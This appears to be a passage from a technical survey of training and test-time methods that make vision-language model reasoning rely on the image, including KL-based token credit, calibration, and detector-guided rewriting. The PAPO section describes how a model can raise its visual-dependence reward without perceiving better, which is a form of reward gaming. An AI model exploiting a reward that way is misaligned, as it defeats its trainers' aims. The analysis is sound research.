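| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 36.1 | 31.6 |

The choice of scorer made little difference, but without the factual checks, accuracy on questions about fine detail hardly improved. Two further rounds raised the overall score to 38.9 percent, but fine-grained perception stayed about the same (33.2).

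The checks are also the weak point. The same VLM writes the responses and answers the questions used to check them, so it can mark its own mistakes as correct. Including the correct answer in the prompt offers some protection, but not when two errors cancel out and leave the final answer correct.

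## Feedback from comparing predictions with and without the image

A model's own predictions can also provide feedback, without boxes, a judge or a separate verifier. After the model has written a rollout, a program masks much of the image and recomputes the probabilities for every next token, leaving the text unchanged. A large change in the probabilities at a token means the token depends on the image. SAFE makes a similar comparison while the model writes. The methods in this section make it during training, mostly for credit assignment, or deciding how much each token should share in a rollout's reward or penalty. The comparison adds little training time, about 11 percent per step for Xiao and colleagues.

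### A color word and a connective

The usual measure of the change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Let P(v) be the probability of the next token v with the full image and P′(v) its probability with the masked image. The token's visual dependence S is

S = KL(P ‖ P′) = Σᵥ P(v) × ln(P(v) / P′(v))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. In this invented example, the model considers only three words at each point.

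| Text so far | Full image | Masked image | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mug on the right is | red 0.90, blue 0.05, white 0.05 | red 0.30, blue 0.30, white 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Two are on the left and one is on the right, | so 0.80, and 0.15, but 0.05 | so 0.75, and 0.18, but 0.07 | 0.007 |

For the color word, the three terms are 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.30) ≈ 0.99, 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.30) ≈ −0.09 and 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.40) ≈ −0.10. The connective follows from the text, so masking the image hardly changes the prediction.

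Most tokens depend little on the image. In *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026), 3.2 percent of about a million reasoning tokens accounted for 74.1 percent of the total visual dependence. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) found that the most dependent tokens were mainly numbers, geometric terms and logical operators. Connectives can also rank fairly high. In one geometry proof, "Since" and "Therefore" were among the top 40 percent.

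To compute S, the program masks random patches instead of the region the model cites, and it keeps the chain fixed. S therefore does not measure evidence dependence the way this field's intervention tests do. As with SAFE's measure, a word that the chain repeats scores low even if it first came from the image.

### Rewarding the difference itself

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 wrong answers from a model trained with GRPO and attributed 67 percent of them to perception errors. Their method, PAPO, trains the model to increase the KL divergence while it also pursues right answers:

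J = J_GRPO + γ × KL(P ‖ P′) − η₁ × H(P) − η₂ × H(P′)

Training maximizes J, and γ, η₁ and η₂ are weights. H is the entropy, −Σ P(v) ln P(v), which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows with its uncertainty.

The two entropy terms are a safeguard, because the KL divergence has no upper limit and a model can raise it without perceiving anything better. If the model lowers the probability of "red" on the masked image from 0.30 to 0.01 and splits the rest evenly between "blue" and "white", S rises from 0.80 to about 3.8, although the prediction for the real image has not changed.

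Training did go wrong in this way. With γ at 0.02, the average accuracy of a three-billion-parameter model rose from 47.9 to 49.9 percent. With γ at 0.04, it collapsed to 34.4 percent despite the entropy terms. A seven-billion-parameter model collapsed even at 0.02 unless the researchers added a safeguard, and its reasoning filled with unrelated words. Masking the whole image made training collapse sooner. The researchers chose the entropy terms because both entropies rose during a collapse. The trick with "red" would instead lower the entropy on the masked image, so the terms do not directly prevent it.

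With the safeguard, the larger model's average over nine scores rose from 58.8 to 61.7 percent. About three fifths of that gain came from one counting benchmark, where accuracy rose from 73.9 to 89.8 percent. Perception errors, which are more relevant to visual support than the accuracy scores are, fell by 30.5 percent in a manual check.

PAPO's largest reported gain, from 55.0 to 63.2 percent, is over a collapsed run of DAPO, a later variant of GRPO. When Huang and colleagues stabilized DAPO with an entropy penalty and tested on a slightly different set of benchmarks, PAPO scored only 0.3 points higher.

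### Training on the most dependent tokens

Huang and colleagues' own method, VPPO, uses S to distribute credit instead of rewarding high S. Only the 40 percent of tokens with the highest S in each rollout affect the training update. VPPO also multiplies the rollout's advantage by a factor that grows with its average S. The factor applies to negative advantages too, so a rollout that relied heavily on the image and failed gets a larger penalty than one that failed by guessing from the text.

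The researchers compared ways of choosing the tokens, leaving out the factor for whole rollouts. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of Qwen2.5-VL-7B over eight benchmarks.

| Tokens used for the update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All (DAPO) | 55.0 |
| A random 40 percent | 54.8 |
| The 40 percent with the highest entropy | 55.7 |
| The 40 percent with the highest S | 57.1 |

The random-selection control shows that the gain does not come merely from updating on fewer tokens. Adding the factor for whole rollouts raised accuracy to 57.5 percent. With 32 billion parameters, VPPO scored 64.6 percent and DAPO 63.5.

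*Bridging Perception and Reasoning* (2026) seems to contradict this result. It found that training on only the most image-dependent tokens was worse than training on all tokens, because the model also has to learn to reason. Both findings can be true if VPPO's 40 percent includes many inference tokens, which is likely since most of the image dependence is concentrated in so few tokens. In *Residual Visual Credit Optimization*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing between training on a subset and treating all tokens equally. They divide a fixed amount of credit among all the tokens in each rollout, giving more to those that depend more on the image.

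### Comparing tokens with those in successful rollouts

*Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) combines visual dependence with entropy. Zhang and Liao had Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer 100 questions 128 times each. In chains that led to right answers, entropy fell as visual dependence rose, so the image helped narrow the model's choice of words. In chains that led to wrong answers, entropy stayed high even at tokens that depended strongly on the image. They call this "non-resolving grounding". For example, the image might rule out "white" but leave both "red" and "blue" likely.

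Their method, TPAE, looks for tokens that behave unlike the same token in successful rollouts. For each question, it takes the rollouts with right answers and collects the pair z = (S, H) for every occurrence of a token, such as "red". It then fits a two-dimensional normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much S and H vary and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a new occurrence is:

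M = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

If S and H vary independently, M² is the sum of the two squared deviations, each counted in standard deviations. TPAE penalizes a token if M exceeds 3.03, because 99 percent of draws from such a distribution lie within that distance. With A for the rollout's ordinary advantage, the token's advantage becomes

A_token = A + sigmoid(min(0, 3.03 − M)) − 0.5

The sigmoid turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, so a token within the limit keeps its advantage. The penalty cannot exceed 0.5.

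Suppose that in successful rollouts "red" has an average S of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and an average H of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10. In a failed rollout, "red" has an S of 0.60 and an H of 0.90, which are 1 and 5 standard deviations from their averages. M is √(1 + 25) ≈ 5.10, and the penalty is 0.5 − sigmoid(−2.07) ≈ 0.39. If the rollout's advantage was −1.73, subtracting the penalty gives this token an advantage of −2.12.

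TPAE counts a rollout as successful based only on its final answer, so the rollout that mistakes a bowl for a mug and still answers "three" contributes to the reference distributions. A word that appears in no successful rollout has no reference distribution, so it gets no extra penalty even if it names an object that isn't in the image.

### What the outlying tokens were

In the failed chains, 7.64 percent of tokens lay more than three standard deviations from the reference. Only about 1 percent would do so if they followed the fitted distribution. Three annotators examined 200 of these outliers, each from a different chain. They classified 68.5 percent as perception errors, 18.8 percent as reasoning errors and 3.7 percent as harmless. (Since 18.8 percent of 200 is not a whole number, the figures probably pool the annotators' 600 labels.)

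This supports the idea that the outliers tend to occur where something has gone wrong, but it does not show how precisely they locate the error. Failed chains averaged 547 tokens, and 7.64 percent of that is about 42 outliers per chain. Few chains can contain 42 separate mistakes, so many outliers must belong to the same mistake or its consequences. The annotators also did not label ordinary tokens from the failed chains for comparison, and many of those might have been perception errors too.

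The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks, in percent.

| Model and training | Without TPAE | With TPAE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 43.9 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO | 45.0 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GRPO | 58.3 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, DAPO | 58.9 | 61.4 |

In the same evaluation, VPPO scored 47.6 percent and the DAPO version of PAPO scored 46.4 percent, both with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. TPAE therefore leads VPPO by about one point with DAPO and by almost zero with GRPO.

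The main ablation varied the limit on M, with lower limits penalizing more tokens. With GRPO and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy was 47.0 percent at a limit of 2.45 and 47.3 percent at 3.26. All three limits tested beat plain GRPO by at least three points, so the exact value matters little. A more informative test would use only S, only H, or the same penalties on random tokens, since the gain might come mostly from penalizing uncertainty. The benchmarks also score only answers, so they cannot show whether the perception steps became more accurate.

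### A misread image also changes the prediction

Visual dependence does not make a statement true. Suppose the object in the middle of the shelf is a bowl, and the model has written "The object in the middle is a". With the full image, it gives "mug" a probability of 0.85, "bowl" 0.10 and "vase" 0.05. With the masked image, the probabilities are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. S is about 0.67. If the model had recognized the bowl and given "bowl" 0.85 and "mug" 0.10 with the full image, S would be the same.

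PAPO would reward both predictions equally. VPPO would probably select the false word for training and would reinforce it if the rollout still reached the right answer. TPAE might detect an uncertain misreading, but a confident one has low entropy and can look just like a correct reading.

*Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) reports that visual dependence correlates strongly with factual truth. S is therefore a useful signal on average, but it cannot show that an individual sentence is true.

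Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, deal with a related problem, tokens whose probabilities change when the image changes in ways that do not matter. They add faint noise that leaves the content of the image intact and measure a second divergence, S′. A token's score is then

S × max(0, 1 − S′ / (S + η))

where η is a small constant. Ignoring η, a token with an S of 0.8 keeps a score of 0.7 if S′ is 0.1 but only 0.1 if S′ is 0.7. On a three-billion-parameter model, PRPO averaged 54.0 percent and VPPO 52.1. The noise test filters out unstable readings, but a model that sees a mug instead of a bowl every time would pass it.

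### Separate confidence for seeing and inferring

A model could at least warn users when its confidence in its reading of the image is low. Xiao and colleagues' VL-Calibration trains a model to give one confidence score for its description of the image and another for its reasoning. These scores are explicit numbers that researchers can compare with accuracy, whereas the chest X-ray study rated the tone of an explanation.

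Expected calibration error (ECE), the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy, makes that comparison. With N answers in ten groups, the formula is

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m. Suppose 60 of 100 answers have an average confidence of 0.9 but an accuracy of 0.75, and the other 40 have a confidence and an accuracy of 0.5. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

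Right and wrong answers provide a target for the combined confidence c, but the training data have no labels for whether the description is true. VL-Calibration therefore computes a substitute, ln(KL) − ln(H), averaging both quantities over the description. It is high when the description depends on the image and the model is certain of its words. After rescaling it to a value s between 0 and 1, the reward is

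R = y − 2(c − y)² − 0.4(c_vis − s)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c_vis is the stated visual confidence.

The substitute is informative but far from reliable. Measured against Gemini 3 Pro's judgments of 1,500 image descriptions, s had an AUROC of 0.746, so it ranked a correct description above an incorrect one about three quarters of the time. A confident misreading of the bowl would still get a high s. VL-Calibration also slightly reduces the penalty for such a misreading. In a rollout with a negative advantage, it multiplies each description token's advantage by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1, and the most certain tokens get 0.9.

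Like the 4B version of Qwen3-VL, the 8B version became much better calibrated, and its average ECE fell from 0.401 to 0.071. These are the results of adding the parts step by step to the 4B version:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence (RLCR, an earlier method) | 70.4 | 0.167 |
| Two confidences, no visual target | 70.1 | 0.164 |
| Visual target from entropy only | 68.8 | 0.119 |
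| Visual target from KL only | 70.9 | 0.124 |
| Visual target from both | 71.5 | 0.121 |
| Both, with the adjusted penalties | 72.7 | 0.098 |

Splitting the confidence in two had almost no effect by itself. The visual target helped, but entropy alone lowered ECE as much as the combination did, and it needs no masked image. The image comparison seems to have mattered more for accuracy and stable training. The model's predictions became too narrow with entropy alone, and its uncertainty grew uncontrollably with KL alone.

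When the researchers removed the images from DynaMath, a benchmark of mathematical questions, the trained model's average confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.22, while the original model's fell only from 0.93 to 0.70. But the most common cause of the trained model's confident wrong answers was still an invented or misread visual detail.

When Yang, Han and colleagues swapped descriptions, the model's stated confidence often stayed nearly unchanged. They also blocked the model's attention to its whole chain before it stated its confidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, this lowered the original 4B model's confidence by 0.043 on average but raised the trained model's by 0.012. In another test, they planted a single error in the description, the reasoning or the answer. The trained model's confidence was on average only 0.053 higher for the correct version than for the one with the error, and errors in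 the description made the least difference.

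## Correcting a chain while the model answers

Retraining a VLM takes many examples and a lot of computing power, and a retrained model still makes mistakes. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and correct each response as the model produces it. This requires deciding when and how to intervene. Rewriting every sentence would disturb good descriptions and inferences, while intervening too rarely would leave errors in place. SAGE adjusts the model's computation throughout the response. Uppaal and colleagues instead use a detector to find false perception steps and have the model rewrite only those.

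### Rewriting one sentence at a time

The model first writes a complete chain. The detector compares it with the image and returns the first false perception step. The program discards everything after that step, because later sentences may build on the error. The model then receives the image, the question, the chain up to that point and a note that the last sentence describes the image incorrectly. It rewrites only that sentence, and the detector checks the new version. Once the detector accepts a rewrite, or three rewrites have failed, the model continues the chain from there. The detector checks the new sentences in the same way, and the process ends when the detector finds no more errors.

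On the shelf with two red mugs on the left, a red bowl in the middle and a red mug on the right, the process might go like this:

| Stage | Sentence | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Two red mugs are on the left. | Accepts |
| First draft | A third red mug is in the middle. | Rejects |
| First rewrite | A red cup is in the middle. | Rejects |
| Second rewrite | A red bowl is in the middle. | Accepts |
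| Continuation | Another red mug is on the right. | Accepts |
| Continuation | That makes three red mugs. | Accepts |

This works only if the model mentions the mug on the right when it continues. The detector cannot ensure that, because it checks only what the chain contains. If the model stopped after the bowl, it would count two mugs. The two errors in the first draft cancel out, so correcting only one of them would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

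The model had to rewrite 5,532 sentences. The first attempt fixed 2,096 (38 percent), the second 794 and the third 425, while the other 2,217 (40 percent) still failed. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that the model lacks the visual knowledge to describe the details in these sentences correctly. Some of the rejected sentences may also have been true, in which case rewriting could not improve them. The published procedure keeps the last failed version and moves on, so the user may receive without warning a sentence that the detector has rejected.

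### Results with three detectors

Uppaal and colleagues tested three detectors on the 300 questions of MMVP. ThinkLite-VL wrote and rewrote all the chains, so only the detector differed. The table shows answer accuracy and the unfaithful perception rate (UPR), the share of perception steps that a judge model labels false.

| Detector | UPR (%) | Accuracy (%) | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 35.0 | 105 |
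| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7 | 39.7 | 119 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1 | 32.0 | 96 |
| ThinkLite-VL itself | 6.5 | 33.3 | 100 |

The two large detectors removed 75 to 80 percent of the measured errors, while ThinkLite-VL removed only 23 percent by checking itself. ThinkLite-VL can evidently write a better sentence once the wrong one is flagged, but it rarely finds the error without help.

The accuracy figures are less certain, because the paper does not report how many answers changed in each direction. By McNemar's test, the net gain of 14 answers with Claude is significant only if at most 51 answers switched between right and wrong, and the net loss of nine with Qwen only if at most 21 did. The gap of 23 answers between Claude and Qwen is more certain, since it would be significant even if the two runs differed on 137 questions.

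Qwen's detector thus produced almost as low a UPR as Claude's but clearly fewer right answers. One possible reason is that a rewrite can pass a detector by becoming vague. For example, "An object is in the middle" is true but doesn't help count mugs. Qwen may also have rejected more true sentences that were needed for the answer.

The accuracies are also surprisingly low. MMVP questions have two options, so guessing would get about half right. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 51.5 to 69.4 percent for six other models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base of ThinkLite-VL. The scoring methods may differ, and the scoring program may have marked some of ThinkLite-VL's responses wrong because it could not identify the chosen option. If so, part of the change in accuracy could come from clearer answers rather than better perception.

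Larger benchmarks provide firmer evidence. With Claude 3.7 as the detector, ThinkLite-VL's UPR on MMEvalPro fell from 13.4 to 4.8 percent, and its accuracy rose from 78.7 to 82.8 percent. On HallusionBench, its UPR fell from 22.0 to 7.9 percent, and its accuracy rose from 55.3 to 64.3 percent. The UPR also fell for three other models on MMVP, but their accuracy did not always improve. MM-Eureka gained 20 correct answers and Ocean-R1 gained one, while OpenVLThinker, the most accurate of the three, lost nine.

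Some of the gains may come from Claude's ability to read the image. Suppose the question is whether a mug's handle points left or right, and the model writes "left". If the detector rejects that sentence, "right" is the only sensible rewrite, so the rejection reveals the answer. The paper does not report how many questions Claude answers correctly by itself, which is needed to measure this effect. A second useful control would be to rewrite randomly chosen sentences, because regenerating part of a chain can change the answer even if the original version was true.

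### A detector and a judge from the same family

Uppaal and colleagues chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet as their detector after comparing five methods on chains from MMEvalPro. The table gives each method's F1 score for false steps.

| Detector | F1 for false steps |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 97.8 |
| ThinkLite-VL, prompted to check its own steps | 30.8 |
| SAPLMA (uses internal activity) | 25.4 |
| HaloScope (uses internal activity) | 14.9 |
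| Nearest neighbors (uses internal activity) | 8.9 |

The score of 97.8 measures how closely two Claude models agree, because the reference labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet. Both models agreed only moderately with people on how many steps were false. The comparison also used mostly the first two steps of each chain, because longer chains were rarer. This matters for detectors that use internal activity, because a simple classifier trained on the first two steps lost about 10 points of AUROC on later ones.

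Claude 4 Sonnet also judged the corrected chains. Suppose a model writes 1,000 perception steps, of which 100 are false, and both Claude models miss the same 30. The detector flags the other 70, and the model rewrites them. If 20 of the rewrites contain new errors that both Claude models also miss, 50 false steps remain. The judge would report a drop from 7 percent to zero, while the true rate fell from 10 percent to 5. The process makes these undetected errors more likely, because the model keeps rewriting a sentence until the detector accepts it or the attempts run out.

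Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice text questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared somewhat more errors than others. Models judging others usually overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from their own company.

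Agreement within one model family cannot explain the whole improvement, because Claude 4 still measured a drop from 8.4 to 2.1 percent with Qwen's detector, and Qwen is not a Claude model. But the most accurate models in Kim and colleagues' study had highly correlated errors even across companies, so a judge from another company would solve only part of the problem. More judges may not solve it either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), the best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel in every condition. Having people label a sample of corrected chains would be a better test. In Uppaal and colleagues' human check, people labeled only the original chains.

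### Why models are poor at checking themselves

A model that could check its own description would not need an outside detector. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six open models could check their own answers to questions about medical images. Each model answered a question and then, in a new context, judged whether that answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0 percent of their wrong answers. They also judged one another's wrong answers without being told which model had written them. After the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was and how plausible its errors were, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had written the answer itself.

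Hiding the old answer and asking the question again did not help much, because 79.0 percent of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it. When a model revised its answers over five rounds using its own verdicts, it corrected only 1.5 to 5.9 percent of the wrong ones, depending on the dataset.

Self-checking worked better when the question was narrower. In Jin and colleagues' method, MirageCheck, the model answers again without seeing its first answer. If the two answers are "mug" and "bowl", it writes a neutral question that separates them, such as whether the object has a handle. A fresh run answers this question given only the image. Another run decides which of the two original answers that observation supports, and the program keeps the first answer only if it is the one supported. On average, the share of wrong answers that MirageCheck accepted was 14.6 percentage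 points lower than for the best method that hides the original answer. However, MirageCheck can catch an error only if the second attempt gives a different answer, and most second attempts repeated the first answer. It also checks final answers rather than the sentences of a chain.

*Aha Moment Revisited* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in geometry. VLAA-Thinker-7B answered 48.3 percent of the questions correctly with one response each. Accuracy fell to 44.3 percent when the model wrote several responses and chose the best one itself, and to 46.2 percent when it chose without seeing the image. Taking the most common answer gave 52.1 percent. Most of the other models also did better with the most common answer than with the one they chose, though the differences were often small.

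Another way to decide when to intervene is to monitor the model's attention. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (Jana, Mittal and Singh, 2026) adjusts the model's internal vectors only when its attention suggests that it is relying less on the image. The method needs no outside model and generates text at 80 percent of the normal speed. But a model can attend to a bowl and still call it a mug, an error this kind of detector would miss.

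### Repairing only the final answer

Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, correct the answer without changing the chain. Their method, TVER, is based on the observation that a chain can favor a wrong option while the image still supports the right one. On questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered incorrectly, the right option was slightly more probable than the wrong one before the chain began (0.285 against 0.268). After the first quarter of the chain, the wrong option was more probable, and it remained so.

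The researchers measured the image's support for each option by comparing the option's probability with the original image to its probability with blank, blurred or unrelated images. At the end of these chains, the original image raised the right option's probability by 0.074 on average and the wrong option's by 0.015. In a similar measurement inside the network, the right option had more support from the image than the wrong option in 61.3 percent of the wrong answers, where 50 percent would indicate no difference. Giving the image more weight may not help in the other cases.

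TVER has three stages:

1. The model answers normally, and the program records its attention weights and internal vectors.
2. The program selects the text most likely to have influenced the answer, which is every mention of the chosen option plus the last sentence of the chain. It also selects the quarter of the image tokens that best match the question and options, giving less priority to those that most of the text attends to anyway.
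3. The model answers again after the same chain, but the program moves some of its attention from the selected text to the selected image tokens.

If M is the share of attention on the selected text, the amount moved is

m = min(0.6 × M, 0.20)

TVER moves an amount equal to 60 percent of M, up to a limit of 0.20. It therefore moves 0.18 when M is 0.30, and 0.20 when M is 0.50. It does this only in the last two thirds of the layers and while the model writes the answer.

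Across six models and five benchmarks, accuracy rose by an average of 2.6 points. TVER beat the best of four earlier training-free methods by an average of only 0.7 points. The table shows the individual changes for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two benchmarks, calculated from the reported percentages.

| Benchmark | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| TreeBench | 23 of 255 | 4 of 150 |
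| V* Bench | 8 of 45 | 2 of 146 |

The net gain of six answers on V* Bench could be due to chance, since its 95 percent interval starts at zero. The TreeBench result probably includes questions used for tuning, because Pan and colleagues chose TVER's settings on TreeBench questions and appear to report the result for all 405 questions in the benchmark. No tuning questions came from the other benchmarks, and accuracy rose on all of them for every model.

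Much of the gain depends on which image tokens receive attention. In a separate comparison using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the full method raised accuracy by 3.2 points. Moving attention to random image tokens raised it by only 0.4 points, the same as answering again without moving attention.

TVER does not make the chain more accurate. If the chain counts the bowl as a fourth mug and TVER changes the answer from "four" to "three", the user gets the right answer after a chain that supports "four". Lyu and colleagues found that models sometimes answer correctly after a false chain even without TVER, and TVER makes this happen more often. This is useful if only the answer matters, but a user who checks the answer against the chain may reject the correct answer.

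### Sampling new versions of each step

In *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models at Test Time*, Jiang, Ni and colleagues (2026) have the model write alternative versions of its reasoning and keep those that score well. They guide this process with a bank of plans that worked on other questions. A plan is a sequence of up to seven kinds of step, such as breaking down the problem, detecting something in the image, logical reasoning and verification.

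To build the bank, the researchers had Qwen3-VL-8B try different plans on 34,000 questions. They kept about 24,000 of the questions, each with the plan that most reliably led to the right answer. For a new question, the program finds similar questions in the bank and combines their plans by majority vote. A plan might consist of visual detection followed by logical reasoning, but it contains no facts about the new image.

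The model then writes one step at a time. After each step, it proposes new versions of the last part of the chain, going back at most two steps. The program decides whether to accept a new version Y′ in place of the current version Y with the Metropolis-Hastings rule:

probability of acceptance = min(1, [p(Y′) × q(Y | Y′)] / [p(Y) × q(Y′ | Y)])

Here p is a version's score, and q(Y′ | Y) is the probability of proposing Y′ when the current version is Y. The q terms correct for versions that the model proposes more often than others. If this ratio is 0.4, the program accepts the new version 40 percent of the time. Occasionally accepting a worse version keeps the search from getting stuck.

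The score p is higher for text to which the model gives high probability, with little uncertainty and little repetition. It also compares each token's probability with the real image and with a masked one. If a token is half as likely with the real image, the program multiplies its probability by about 0.44. The score then raises probabilities to the fourth power, so this one token reduces the score of the whole text to about 4 percent of what it would have been. A token that is more likely with the real image gets no penalty, so the comparison misses confident misreadings, like those used in training.

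The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks and the number of tokens relative to one ordinary response. The token counts come from three of the benchmarks and include the extra computation for the masked image.

| Method (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary response | 52.0 | 1 |
| Sampling without stored plans | 54.6 | 22–23 times |
| Sampling with stored plans | 54.3 | 15–18 times |

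The plans saved computation but did not raise accuracy, since sampling whole responses without them was slightly more accurate. Most of the gain came from favoring probable text, which by itself raised accuracy to 53.4 percent. The paper does not compare the method with a majority vote over 15 ordinary responses, which would take about as much computation.

Jiang and colleagues show one chain that improved as intended. The question requires removing certain objects from a scene and counting the rest. The model first left a brown cylinder out of its list, then included it in a new version and reached the right count. Uppaal's detector could not have flagged this error, because it was an omission. However, this is a single example, and the study did not measure how many steps were true before and after sampling. The share of image captions containing an invented object hardly changed, from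 38.8 percent with ordinary decoding to 38.6 percent with sampling that favored probable text and used the masked image.

### Cost and outside help

The three methods differ in what they need and what they change.

| | Stepwise rewriting | Final-answer repair | Guided sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | Calls to a large detector and up to three rewrites per flagged sentence | About 0.3 times an ordinary response | About 14 to 17 times an ordinary response |
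| Outside VLM | Needed for every response | None | Needed only to build the bank |
| Access to the model | Text output | Attention weights and internal vectors | Token probabilities |
| Changes the chain | Yes | No | Yes |
| Measured truth of the steps | Yes, with a related judge | No | No |

Uppaal and colleagues do not report how much computation rewriting takes in total, which depends on how many errors the detector finds. Their method is the only one of the three that works with a model available only through a text interface, provided that the interface returns the full chain and lets the program continue it from a chosen sentence. Many commercial services do neither. Final-answer repair takes little enough computation to add to another method. Pan and colleagues combined TVER with VISTA, which steers the model while it writes the chain. For both models they tested, the combination was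 more accurate than either method alone on all five benchmarks.
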